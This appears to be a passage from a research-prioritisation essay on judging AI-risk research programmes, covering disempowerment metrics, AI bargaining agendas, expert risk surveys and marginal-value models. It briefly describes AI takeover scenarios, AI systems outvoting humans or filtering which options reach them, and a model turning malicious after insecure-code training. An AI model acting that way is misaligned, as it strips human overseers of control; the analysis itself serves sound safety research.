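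Sharma and colleagues chose this individual form of disempowerment partly because they could study it in single conversations. It is quite different from the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A worker who loses her job to AI may understand what is happening and act on her own values throughout, yet still lose her bargaining power. A whole society could lose its influence this way without a single distorted conversation. The two forms may be connected, since teams of people and AI that express distorted values could outcompete people working alone, but Sharma and colleagues argue this without measuring it.

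Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, come closer to the original idea. They examine *decisive coalitions*, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, and propose tracking their distribution, minimum size and membership.

In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, which gives ten minimal decisive coalitions. If AI systems replace two of the people, each of these coalitions still includes at least one human. If an AI system replaces a third person, the three systems can decide everything without human consent. The smallest decisive coalition has three members throughout, so detecting this change requires recording who the members are, not just how many there are.

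Even that record could mislead, because the human coalitions would look intact if five people still held all the seats but approved whatever an AI system recommended. Moon and Boudreaux recognise the related problem that AI can gain power by controlling which options reach human decision-makers. They recommend that researchers design tests for such changes, which shows how much work is still needed to turn the model into a usable measure.

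General measures of power have faults too. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) criticises a measure that averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals, because it gives a high score to someone who receives large rewards whatever they do. A citizen with a generous income from AI profits and no say in government could therefore look powerful.

The programme's weakest stage is relevance, because no existing measure clearly tracks the loss that the theory describes. Its results may also be difficult to use, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that removed such conversations might please its customers less. The time remaining is unknown because nobody has found the thresholds. However, the field is only a few years old, so its lack of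 a good measure is weak evidence that none is possible.

### Conflict and suffering as the measure of success

The Center on Long-Term Risk measures success by suffering averted. In an agenda it has since replaced, it described its main concern as the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AI systems. A programme to prevent such suffering could succeed completely without making human extinction less likely, and an assessor who counted only reductions in extinction risk would then give it no credit.

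The Center has two main agendas. One is about how language models acquire malicious traits such as spite and sadism. The other is about bargaining, and DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out the plan for it. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with.

Suppose two AI systems both want the same 100 units of some resource. A war would destroy 40 units and give each side an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each can expect 30. If they agree to honour the outcome of a simulated war instead, nothing is destroyed and each can expect 50. They can do this without agreeing on what a fair division would be.

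Another method gives an AI system a *surrogate goal*, which it cares about slightly more than its original goal. An enemy who wants to threaten the system will then threaten the surrogate. If the surrogate is harmless, such as keeping a certain meaningless number off a screen, the enemy can carry out the threat without hurting anyone.

Under these methods, a system that expects a simulated war has less to lose if negotiation fails, so it may demand more. Its opponent may anticipate this and refuse to take part. DiGiovanni wants to establish when each side would still choose to take part, and how a system could prove that it has not raised its demands.

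The programme's relevance depends on what other research achieves. Work the Center published in 2022 describes two cases in which separate technical research on conflict would make no difference. In one, AI systems always avoid costly conflicts without help. In the other, aligning them with their overseers' intentions is both necessary and sufficient to prevent the conflicts those overseers would reject. If alignment is sufficient but not necessary, research on conflict could still help when alignment fails.

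Timing matters because early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might make commitments that rule out these methods later. To get the research used, DiGiovanni plans to write a case aimed at technical staff at AI companies and to ask only for precautions that take little effort.

The effect is the most doubtful stage because, as DiGiovanni acknowledges, advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway. If they did so in 80% of the conflicts where the methods could help, the programme could make a difference in at most the other 20%. That could still justify the work if those conflicts would cause enough suffering. But nobody can observe suffering averted in a future war, so the programme has to rely on tests of current models, and DiGiovanni is unsure how well the results will apply to later systems.

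### Lakatos on progress and degeneration

Around 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging research programmes by how they develop. By "research programme" he meant a series of theories that share a *hard core* of assumptions, which supporters refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, they change less central assumptions instead. A programme is *progressive* if these changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true. It is *degenerating* if the changes only explain away known results. Newton's physics was progressive when Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared as predicted.

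The laboratory trial allows a similar check on the belief that AI helps novices make viruses. In a companion study, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, but the AI group did no better than the internet group. The forecasters also overestimated how many people would succeed without AI, which suggests that they partly misjudged the laboratory work itself.

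People who still hold the belief can reasonably reply that the models were old, or that four hours of training had not taught participants to use them well. To make progress in Lakatos's sense, supporters would have to turn these replies into a prediction that could fail, for instance that trained users of 2026 models will complete the sequence twice as often as people without AI. If such predictions kept failing and supporters always blamed the previous generation of models, the programme would be degenerating.

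The Center's research on malicious traits has a better record. In one experiment on its list of outputs, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. This was a surprise, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction. Later researchers found that explicitly asking for a bad trait during training made the model show less of it afterwards, when nobody asked for it. They suggested that the request removed the pressure on the model to change more generally. Others then reduced that pressure by a different method, which also worked, although the size of the improvement is uncertain. It is a sign of progress when an explanation leads to a new method that works. Researchers at the Center also found that some earlier results were easy to misread, because a model may tie a trait to the wording of its training prompts.

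Research on gradual disempowerment has achieved less by this standard. Sharma and colleagues found that worrying conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. That fits the theory, but a change in who sends feedback could also explain it. A better test would be a prediction that governments become less responsive to voters as more of their revenue comes from AI companies and less from wages.

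Lakatos's standard has limits when applied to a catastrophe that has not happened. Astronomers could test their prediction by waiting for the comet, but no one could test a prediction of human extinction after the event, so researchers can only test predictions about earlier steps on the pathway. A degenerating programme may also address a real danger, in which case the funder needs better research on that danger.

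Lakatos also allowed people to stay with a degenerating programme, hoping it would recover. Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, objected that without a time limit, Lakatos's standards never require anyone to leave. A funder needs a time limit because budgets run out.

### Tests that programmes set for themselves

Researchers usually choose the tests that others use to judge their work. The Center plans to check whether AI models understand safe Pareto improvements and reason about them without clear mistakes. The people who design these tests also believe in the concept, and they may count a sound objection to it as a mistake. Two of the four researchers who studied Claude conversations work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both facts are reasons to involve outsiders, though neither means the results are wrong.

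The trial by Hong and colleagues had such protection. They registered the main outcome before the trial began and the analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI either. One of the two funders, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The estimate of 1.4 has less protection than the main result because they designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

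For the work on conflict, a funder could ask game theorists with no stake in the Center to label the models' answers before seeing the staff's labels. Reviewers should also judge the chain of steps separately from the values behind it. Otherwise a reviewer who cares mostly about extinction may reject sound research because it reflects different values.

Some pathways are also much easier to measure than others, and research on them tends to look better as a result.

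| Pathway | What researchers can count now | What a funder wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Novices who complete laboratory tasks | Attacks prevented |
| Gradual disempowerment | Conversations that might distort a user's judgement | Influence people keep over their institutions |
| Conflict | Bargaining mistakes by present models | Suffering averted in future conflicts |

No entry in the middle column is enough to answer the question to its right, although the laboratory tasks come closest. A funder who required evidence as good as a randomised trial would fund only the work on biology.

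It is better to write down a range for each stage, even if some ranges are wide. If a well-measured programme would remove 1% of its pathway's risk, and a poorly measured one might remove between 0% and 10%, the second could easily be the better choice. The wide range is then a reason to fund better measures and set a deadline for them.

Even an excellent score does not show that a programme deserves funding, because conditional assessment deliberately leaves out the probability and severity of the pathway. A programme that removes 20% of the risk on a pathway with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe lowers the total chance by 0.02 percentage points. The coup audits remove only 2.4% of the risk on their pathway, but they would lower the total chance by 0.12 points if the chance of a coup were 5%. A funder has to account for both probability and severity before comparing programmes.

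Stopping conditions work best when funders and researchers agree on them before the results arrive. DiGiovanni writes that if tests of present models prove less informative than expected, the Center will concentrate on theory and on preparing for AI-assisted research. That is more than many agendas offer, but the Center itself would decide whether the tests had been "less informative than expected". A firmer condition would end the tests if, by a fixed date, a panel of outside experts had not found clear mistakes in realistic negotiations.

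A badly chosen stopping condition can end a good programme. If AI truly doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial the size of the one by Hong and colleagues would have only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A funder who stopped after a non-significant result would therefore be wrong to stop about 64% of the time. It would be safer to stop only when the whole interval lies below the smallest effect that matters. If that threshold were a 1.5-fold increase, the funder would support another trial, because the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 extends above it.

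## Estimating the probability and severity of each pathway

A conditional assessment still requires estimates of how likely a pathway is to end in catastrophe and how much harm it would do. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so most estimates come from asking experts. Their answers depend heavily on how the question defines a catastrophe and what they are asked to assume.

### A survey of 24 risks

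Few surveys compare AI risks with one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) does so using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

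For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

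These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
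| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

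The intervals show how far the panel's average might move with a different sample of similar experts. They don't cover the possibility that the whole panel is wrong. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so some averages come from few people. The number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

The 24 risks don't match the five pathways. AI misalignment is the closest to takeover, at about 17% under business as usual and 9% with mitigations, but a takeover would also require dangerous capabilities. Power centralisation covers both coups and an unfair division of the profits from AI, so a funder can't use the table's 18% as the chance of an AI-enabled coup.

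Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how tractable each risk is, and their two scenarios don't reliably show it. The experts estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, and the chance from power centralisation by about two fifths. But the survey did not specify the mitigations, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a voluntary code. Saeri and colleagues also point out that a risk that starts higher has more room to fall. Even a reliable figure for the fall would describe an effort by the whole of society, which is a poor guide to what one research grant would achieve.

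### Checking the numbers against each other

Suppose that 18 of the risks each have exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, that the other six each have a 5% chance, and that all 24 are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%.

Mitigations barely help. With the five highest risks at their reported levels and the other 19 at 5%, the result is still about 80%.

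Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. They did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they think catastrophes are probably correlated. The 24 averages alone are consistent with any chance of at least one catastrophe from 21.5% to 100%. It would be 21.5% if every other catastrophe happened only alongside one from dangerous capabilities.

Part of the 89% is the same catastrophe counted several times. If a company rushes out a model to beat its rivals, regulators fail to stop it, and terrorists use it to design a virus, an expert could count the resulting pandemic under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons. If the pandemic's true probability is 10% and it is entered as 10% in all four categories, anyone who treats the entries as independent gets a combined probability of 34%.

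The experts' comments suggest that they handled this overlap differently. One put 40% on catastrophe from governance failure because such failure directly causes other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low probability because other categories already cover its consequences. If the 24 headings describe six independent events with a 10% chance each, the total falls from 89% to 47%.

The low threshold, by contrast, makes a high total easier to believe. Saeri and colleagues first defined catastrophic losses as $10 billion, but some risks already cost more than that every year, so they raised the threshold to $100 billion after pilot tests. In several comments, experts put the new threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years, and argued that AI-assisted scams or cyberattacks already exceed it. Another expert noted that if a million software engineers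 earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would be "catastrophic" even in a future that went well for society.

Experts gave a single figure that covered every kind of harm, so the results don't distinguish economic losses from deaths. An estimate of 89% might be fair for the chance that something involving AI costs $100 billion, and far too high for the chance that it kills a million people. Using a single figure also distorts comparisons between risks. With mitigations, unemployment (11%) looks almost as dangerous as weapons (12%), but unemployment could reach the threshold through lost wages alone, while a weapon might kill hundreds of millions.

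People also find small probabilities hard to express. An expert who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may still enter a round 5% to mean "I can't rule it out". One panellist wondered how much of the difference between the two scenarios came from a habit of shifting answers by 5 or 10 points. These small errors add up over a long list of risks. If 24 independent risks each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 21%. If experts round each 1% up to 5%, the estimate rises to 71%.

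Averages can also mislead when experts interpret the question differently. Suppose that nine experts out of ten give a risk 2%, and the tenth gives it 100% because they think losses have already passed the threshold. The average is 11.8%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a funder should look at the spread of answers before using the average.

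### What forecasters say

Some forecasting tournaments include *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. In the tournaments that Saeri and colleagues use for comparison, forecasters estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as at least 800 million deaths. The higher figure is about a sixtieth of the panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities, but the death threshold is 800 times as high as the panel's, so both estimates could be right. In one of these tournaments, forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%.

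Experts on a danger often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The experts may understand the danger better, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried. Saeri et al. invited 826 people to their survey, either directly or through colleagues, but only 20% completed it, and the most worried may have been the keenest to answer. Superforecasters' records on settled questions are limited evidence that they can predict something unprecedented, but better evidence that they don't habitually overstate small chances. A funder has reason to use both groups' estimates, with the superforecasters' near the bottom of the range and the experts' near the top.

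Experts in different fields also disagree. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an essay on such surveys, reports that in one survey from 2012 to 2014, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% among ordinary technical researchers. Wording may matter even when the people are similar. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of 44 people, was surprised that its figures were higher than earlier estimates from the same organisations, and gave as one possible explanation that the surveys had defined the question differently.

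### Conditional estimates

An older survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), estimated the relative likelihood of different pathways to catastrophe. It was sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Three scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control of the future, and the remaining two were war and misuse.

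These are *conditional probabilities*, like the ones in Carlsmith's chain of premises. To turn one into an ordinary probability, multiply it by the chance of the condition:

P(catastrophe through war) = P(AI catastrophe) × P(war | AI catastrophe).

Suppose two people both answer 12% for war. If one thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% and the other thinks it is 1%, their chances of a catastrophe through war are 2.4% and 0.12%. They agree about the relative importance of war, but one thinks a catastrophe through war is twenty times as likely as the other does.

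In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the median answers for the five scenarios all lay between 10% and 12.5%, but few of the researchers thought the scenarios deserved equal attention. Among respondents, 77% gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and every scenario had somebody who gave it 70% or more. The medians are similar because strong opinions in opposite directions offset each other. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

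The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since its respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. By then, 69% had already lowered their estimate for the classic scenario of sudden takeover by a superintelligence since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues note that these respondents may simply have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first. The estimate is a conditional probability, so it can fall because another scenario has become more likely, even if sudden takeover is as dangerous as before.

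### Ratings in place of probabilities

Some analysts prefer ratings to percentages. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, rates catastrophes that result from human decisions about AI. In the table, "decay" means that AI makes civilisation fragile without any single war or takeover.

| Category | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
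| War | Moderate | High |
| Stable totalitarianism | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay | High | Low to moderate |

Martin concludes that war is the biggest threat because it has clear routes to mass destruction and many precedents. He considers totalitarianism unlikely because totalitarian states have been rare and he has found no good evidence that AI would give them an extreme advantage. He finds a mild increase in authoritarianism more plausible. His view of totalitarianism conflicts less with the panel's 18% for power centralisation than it first appears, because the panel's figure includes an unfair division of wealth, which would not make a state totalitarian.

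The ratings are also conditional on AI advancing gradually enough to leave people in charge, and obeying its users well enough for misuse to be the main worry. They therefore can't show whether war is a greater danger than takeover. Martin acknowledges that the underlying scores, from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for the chance of existential catastrophe, rest on intuition.

Scores like these can pick out scenarios for further study, but multiplying them is risky. Suppose that war scores 5 for likelihood and 8 for severity, while decay scores 8 and 4. Multiplication puts war ahead, 40 to 32. If each point on both scales represents a doubling, the expected harm from war is twice that from decay. If each point of likelihood represents a tripling instead, and each point of severity still represents a doubling, the expected harm from decay is about 1.7 times that from war. The ranking therefore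 depends on how much each point represents, which nobody has defined.

### Double counting and unlisted pathways

One way to avoid double counting is to sort catastrophes by their outcome. Martin first asks whether humans go extinct. If they do, he asks whether weapons kill them directly and whether that happens in a war. If they survive, he asks whether a permanent social order ruins their future and whether it is obviously horrible. Each catastrophe within his scope ends up in one category.

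Causes such as competition then have no row of their own. An analyst can adjust the chance of war for how fierce competition is, without counting competition as another catastrophe in the total. A programme that reduces competition still gets credit for lowering the risk in every row it affects.

Saeri and colleagues used a list of risks designed to have no overlaps or gaps, but they concede that an AI-assisted bioweapon plausibly belongs under two headings and that some catastrophes fit none of them neatly. The list also combines risks that other researchers had already described, so a danger nobody had written about could easily be missing.

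Respondents to the survey by Clarke and colleagues gave "Other" a median of 20% and a mean of 25%, more than any named scenario. Most of the alternatives they described had no public write-up at the time. These included failures of automated infrastructure and a gradual erosion of human values. Martin later read the descriptions and based several of his own scenarios on them. So some pathways that look unknowable to a funder may already be familiar to someone in the field.

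Suppose that the pathways on a funder's list have a combined 6% chance of catastrophe, after correction for overlap, and that unlisted pathways account for a quarter of the total risk. The total is then 8%, with 2% from unlisted pathways. Nobody can design a specialised programme for that 2%, but the funder can pay people to look for new scenarios and give some extra credit to defences that would help against many kinds of disaster. The size of that credit is guesswork, but it should be more than zero, because leaving unlisted pathways out of the calculation assumes that the list is complete.

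### Why rankings can outlast the numbers

A ranking of risks can be correct even when the probabilities behind it are badly wrong. If an expert panel puts three risks at 20%, 10% and 5%, and each estimate is ten times too high, the true figures are 2%, 1% and 0.5%. The order and the ratios are the same, so the error often won't affect how a funder divides a fixed budget among the three. It matters much more to someone deciding whether to work on AI at all.

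The Delphi study shows some sign of this stability. Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own expertise. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%), which were both near the top for severity as well. This is only modest evidence because the same people answered both questions, and the agreement didn't extend to the whole list, since overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns and twentieth for severity.

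Errors that affect some risks more than others can change how the risks rank. A low financial threshold inflates the estimate for scams more than the one for takeover, and a short horizon favours dangers that are already visible. The ranking also depends on the measure used. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive version of the Delphi results, can sort the risks by chance of catastrophe or by average severity. False information is in the top five for average severity and misalignment is not, but misalignment has the higher chance of catastrophe, about 17% against 12.8%. Someone who wants to prevent catastrophes should sort by the chance of catastrophe.

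The top five risks are also too close to rank reliably. Their scores differ by only 0.05 on the five-point severity scale, and their intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap. Putting risks in broad groups is safer than treating first and fourth place as different.

### Entering estimates as ranges

Jackson and colleagues report that most existing work on AI catastrophes expresses uncertainty through narrative or a set of scenarios, and offers few methods for assigning probabilities to the scenarios. A range of probabilities is a reasonable compromise, because a funder can't work out how to divide a budget from narrative alone, and a single percentage implies knowledge that nobody has.

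Before choosing a probability estimate, the funder should specify the size of the catastrophe, the period covered and the mitigations assumed. A 21.5% chance of $100 billion in losses by 2030 and a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 can't serve as the two ends of a range, because they describe different outcomes over different periods. Any five-year estimate also depends on when powerful AI arrives.

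The middle of a wide range of estimates is often a poor summary. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% for the chance of an engineered pandemic. The funder should calculate expected deaths from the average, 3.7%, which is nearly four times the middle estimate. Most of that average comes from the 10% estimate, so the funder should examine that one most carefully. If it came from a survey with a low threshold for what counts as a pandemic, it may not belong in the range.

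Experts should also estimate the probability of each size of catastrophe separately, because larger catastrophes are usually less likely. Suppose the same funder thinks the pandemic might kill 1 million, 10 million or 100 million people, again with equal weight. If the uncertainties about probability and severity are unrelated, the expected number of deaths is the average probability, 3.7%, times the average death toll, 37 million, or about 1.4 million. But if the 10% estimate refers to a pandemic that kills 1 million, the 1% estimate to one that kills 10 million and the 0.1% estimate to one that kills 100 million, each pair gives 100,000 expected deaths, and so does their average. Two funders who start from the same six numbers can therefore reach expected death tolls that differ by a factor of 14.

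When comparing pathways, the funder should adjust all the estimates together for any error they share. For example, if a panel may exaggerate every risk, the funder should lower its estimates for both takeover and pandemics. Doubts about a single pathway, such as whether terrorists could make the virus, should change only that pathway's range. Treating every error as independent makes the comparison look more uncertain than it is.

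The funder can then repeat the calculation with different values from each range. If the same pathway ranks first nearly every time, a dispute over whether its probability is 2% or 6% needn't delay the grant. If the order changes, the funder should record which estimate changed it and who supplied that estimate, so that critics of the grant know which number to challenge.

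## The value of additional research on one pathway

After estimating a pathway's probability and severity, a funder estimates how much of the risk one more grant would remove. Funders usually do this by multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness.

### Three factors whose units cancel

The multiplication makes sense only if each factor has units. An essay on tractability, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, uses definitions of this kind:

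| Factor | Definition |
|---|---|
| Importance | Benefit for each 1% of the problem solved |
| Tractability | Percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in total effort |
| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in total effort from one more unit |

The percentages cancel in the multiplication and leave the marginal value.

Suppose a pathway has an expected death toll of one million, and researchers have put 200 researcher-years into it. Solving 1% of the problem would save 10,000 lives in expectation. One more researcher-year increases effort by 0.5%. If a 1% increase in effort solves 0.1% of the problem, that year saves 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 500 lives in expectation.

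The answer does not depend on which deaths an analyst counts as part of the problem. Another analyst might count only the half that research could plausibly prevent. Each 1% of the problem then represents 5,000 deaths instead of 10,000, but the same work solves twice as large a percentage, so a researcher-year still saves 500 lives. Two people can therefore give very different figures for tractability and agree completely about the value of the work.

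Neglectedness is the easiest factor to calculate. If total effort is *R*, one more unit increases it by a fraction 1/*R*. Determining how tractability changes as a field grows is harder.

### Logarithmic returns

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of additional research on a problem when its difficulty is unknown. He considers problems that someone has to solve only once, such as proving a theorem. Each has a difficulty *D*, which is the total effort needed to solve it, and any less effort achieves nothing. Often nobody knows even the order of magnitude of *D*. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for such ignorance is that there is no amount *X* for which someone would put more than 30% probability on *D* lying between *X* and 10*X*.

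If a research question about AI-enabled coups could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years to answer, a funder with no idea where in that range the difficulty lies can take a more neutral view by giving each tenfold step the same chance. The range contains four such steps (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and so on), so each gets a 25% chance. The funder shouldn't treat every number as equally likely, because about 90% of the numbers are above 10,000, and that would amount to confidence that the question is extremely hard.

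In general, if the lowest plausible difficulty is *L* and the highest is *H*, the chance that total effort *R* is enough is

ln(*R* / *L*) / ln(*H* / *L*).

With these figures, each doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years takes 100 more, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 takes 10,000 more. One researcher-year is therefore worth a hundred times as much in the smaller field. This pattern, in which every doubling of total effort adds the same expected benefit, is called *logarithmic returns*. The chance that the next unit of effort solves the problem is the slope of the formula,

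1 / (*R* × ln(*H* / *L*)).

*L* and *H* are fixed, so the chance is proportional to 1/*R*.

Failure so far changes the estimate a little. If 100 researcher-years have produced no answer, the funder can rule out difficulties below 100. Three tenfold steps remain in the range of possible difficulties, so the next doubling of research has a 10% chance of success instead of 7.5%. Cotton-Barratt also tries a distribution of difficulty with no upper limit, and again finds that the chance of success from a fixed amount of extra research is proportional to 1/*R*.

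A pathway usually poses many research questions. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that the total returns of a whole field should also be roughly logarithmic. Researchers tend to answer the easiest questions first, and if the effort required varies over several orders of magnitude, each doubling of total effort answers about as many questions as the last. He points out that new drug approvals in the United States have accumulated at a steady rate while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. He also cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found the same pattern in major scientific discoveries. This evidence is suggestive at best for AI risk, because drug approvals may have failed to speed up for other reasons, and nobody has measured returns in a field that aims to prevent a catastrophe.

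Cotton-Barratt then shows that the model leads back to the three factors. The marginal value of effort is

*kB* / *R*,

where *B* is the benefit of a solution, 1/*R* is neglectedness and *k* is tractability. If *p* is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches *H*, then *k* is roughly *p* / ln(*H* / *R*).

The logarithm makes some disagreements about difficulty unimportant. Suppose two funders are sure that a problem is soluble, but one thinks it will take at most 100 times the effort made so far, and the other thinks it could take up to a million times. Their upper limits differ by a factor of 10,000, but their tractability values, 0.22 and 0.07, differ only by a factor of three.

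The essay on tractability reaches a looser conclusion from the same assumption. It starts with a typical problem, which has a 10% chance of being solved if effort doubles. If a problem were ten times less tractable, effort would have to double ten times, to about a thousand times its present level, to give the same 10% chance. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, and such easy problems rarely stay unsolved if they matter. Most problems worth considering should therefore fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. That range is narrow compared with differences in importance, but a tenfold difference in tractability is still enough to reverse many decisions.

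### Three pathways compared

The next example assumes that the three pathways are equally tractable and that a catastrophe on any of them would do the same harm. All the figures are invented.

| | Takeover | Biological attack | Coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Researcher-years so far | 1,000 | 400 | 50 |
| Chance divided by effort | 0.00010 | 0.000075 | 0.0010 |
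| Fall in the chance from 100 more researcher-years | 0.14 points | 0.10 points | 0.79 points |

The third row gives the relative marginal values. The last row is based on the assumption that doubling the effort on a pathway removes 10% of its risk. A hundred more researcher-years would triple the effort on coups but increase the effort on takeover by only a tenth.

A funder with 100 researcher-years to allocate should put all of them into coup research. That would raise the field's total to 150 and lower its marginal value to 0.00033, which is still more than three times the value for takeover research. Coup research remains the best choice until it has 500 researcher-years, when its marginal value falls to 0.00010, the same as that of takeover research.

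Even if the chance of a coup were 0.5%, a tenth of the estimate, additional research on coups would be as valuable as additional research on takeover. A funder therefore doesn't need a precise probability to decide that the next grant should go to coup research, the smaller field.

But several moderate errors can combine into a large one. If the chance of a coup is a third of the estimate and coup research is also a quarter as tractable as takeover research, the marginal value of coup research falls to 0.000083, and the next 100 researcher-years should go to takeover. Miscounting existing effort can matter as much. If the funder overlooked 450 researcher-years of relevant work, for example by scholars of military coups, the coup field already has 500 researcher-years and more work on it loses its advantage in marginal value.

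The right figure for *R* also depends on what other people will do. Cotton-Barratt was mainly considering problems such as nuclear fusion, where someone will probably find the solution eventually and extra money brings it forward. For a catastrophe, *R* should include all the work that others will complete before the danger arrives, so *R* depends on timelines. Cotton-Barratt suggests assuming that other funders won't react to the new grant, but they may follow it into the field, or decide that the field now has enough money and leave.

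### Where the effort goes

Nobody publishes figures for the total research effort on each pathway. A funder has to estimate it from data on money, publications and staff, and each kind of data leaves out a good deal.

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field growth in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. If all other funding had grown as quickly, annual effort would now be about six times its 2024 level. On the logarithmic model, with effort measured by annual spending, an extra dollar would then achieve about a sixth as much, unless the problem had become more important or more tractable. Coefficient Giving believes the problem has become more urgent, because powerful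 AI may arrive sooner than many experts expected.

These totals can't show which pathways are neglected. Coefficient Giving doesn't divide them by pathway, and apart from one team that plans for short timelines, it organises its AI grantmaking by theme. It counts biosecurity separately, with $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026, although some of that work would help against AI-assisted biological attacks. Some commitments also cover several years. For example, Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are hostile, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Money also doesn't turn directly into research. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

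Publications give more detail about subjects. The three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026, which has yet to take place. An automated classification of their titles and abstracts puts 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, under AI safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. These are some of the subjects:

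| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Training for alignment | 457 |
| Robustness to hostile inputs | 298 |
| Safety with multiple agents | 45 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 9 |
| Biological risk | 3 |

Interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a neural network, has 219 times as many papers as biological risk, but this doesn't mean that the next researcher on biological risk would be worth 219 times as much as the next one on interpretability. Biosecurity specialists mostly publish elsewhere. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, for example, was a large project, but people don't usually send papers like that to machine-learning conferences. The count of nine papers on control is just as misleading, since a single organisation known for that subject has $70 million to spend. The comparison also mixes methods with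 pathways. Interpretability is a method that could help to detect hostile aims or secret loyalties, so its papers don't all belong to one pathway.

Staff numbers come closer to the researcher-years in the formula. A September 2025 count of organisations found about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical staff had grown by about 21% a year. If that rate had always held, the total so far would be about 5.8 times the current annual effort, or roughly 3,500 researcher-years. The real total is probably higher because the count covered organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. It missed many academics and several Chinese institutes, and it listed 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, though a researcher there estimated 18.

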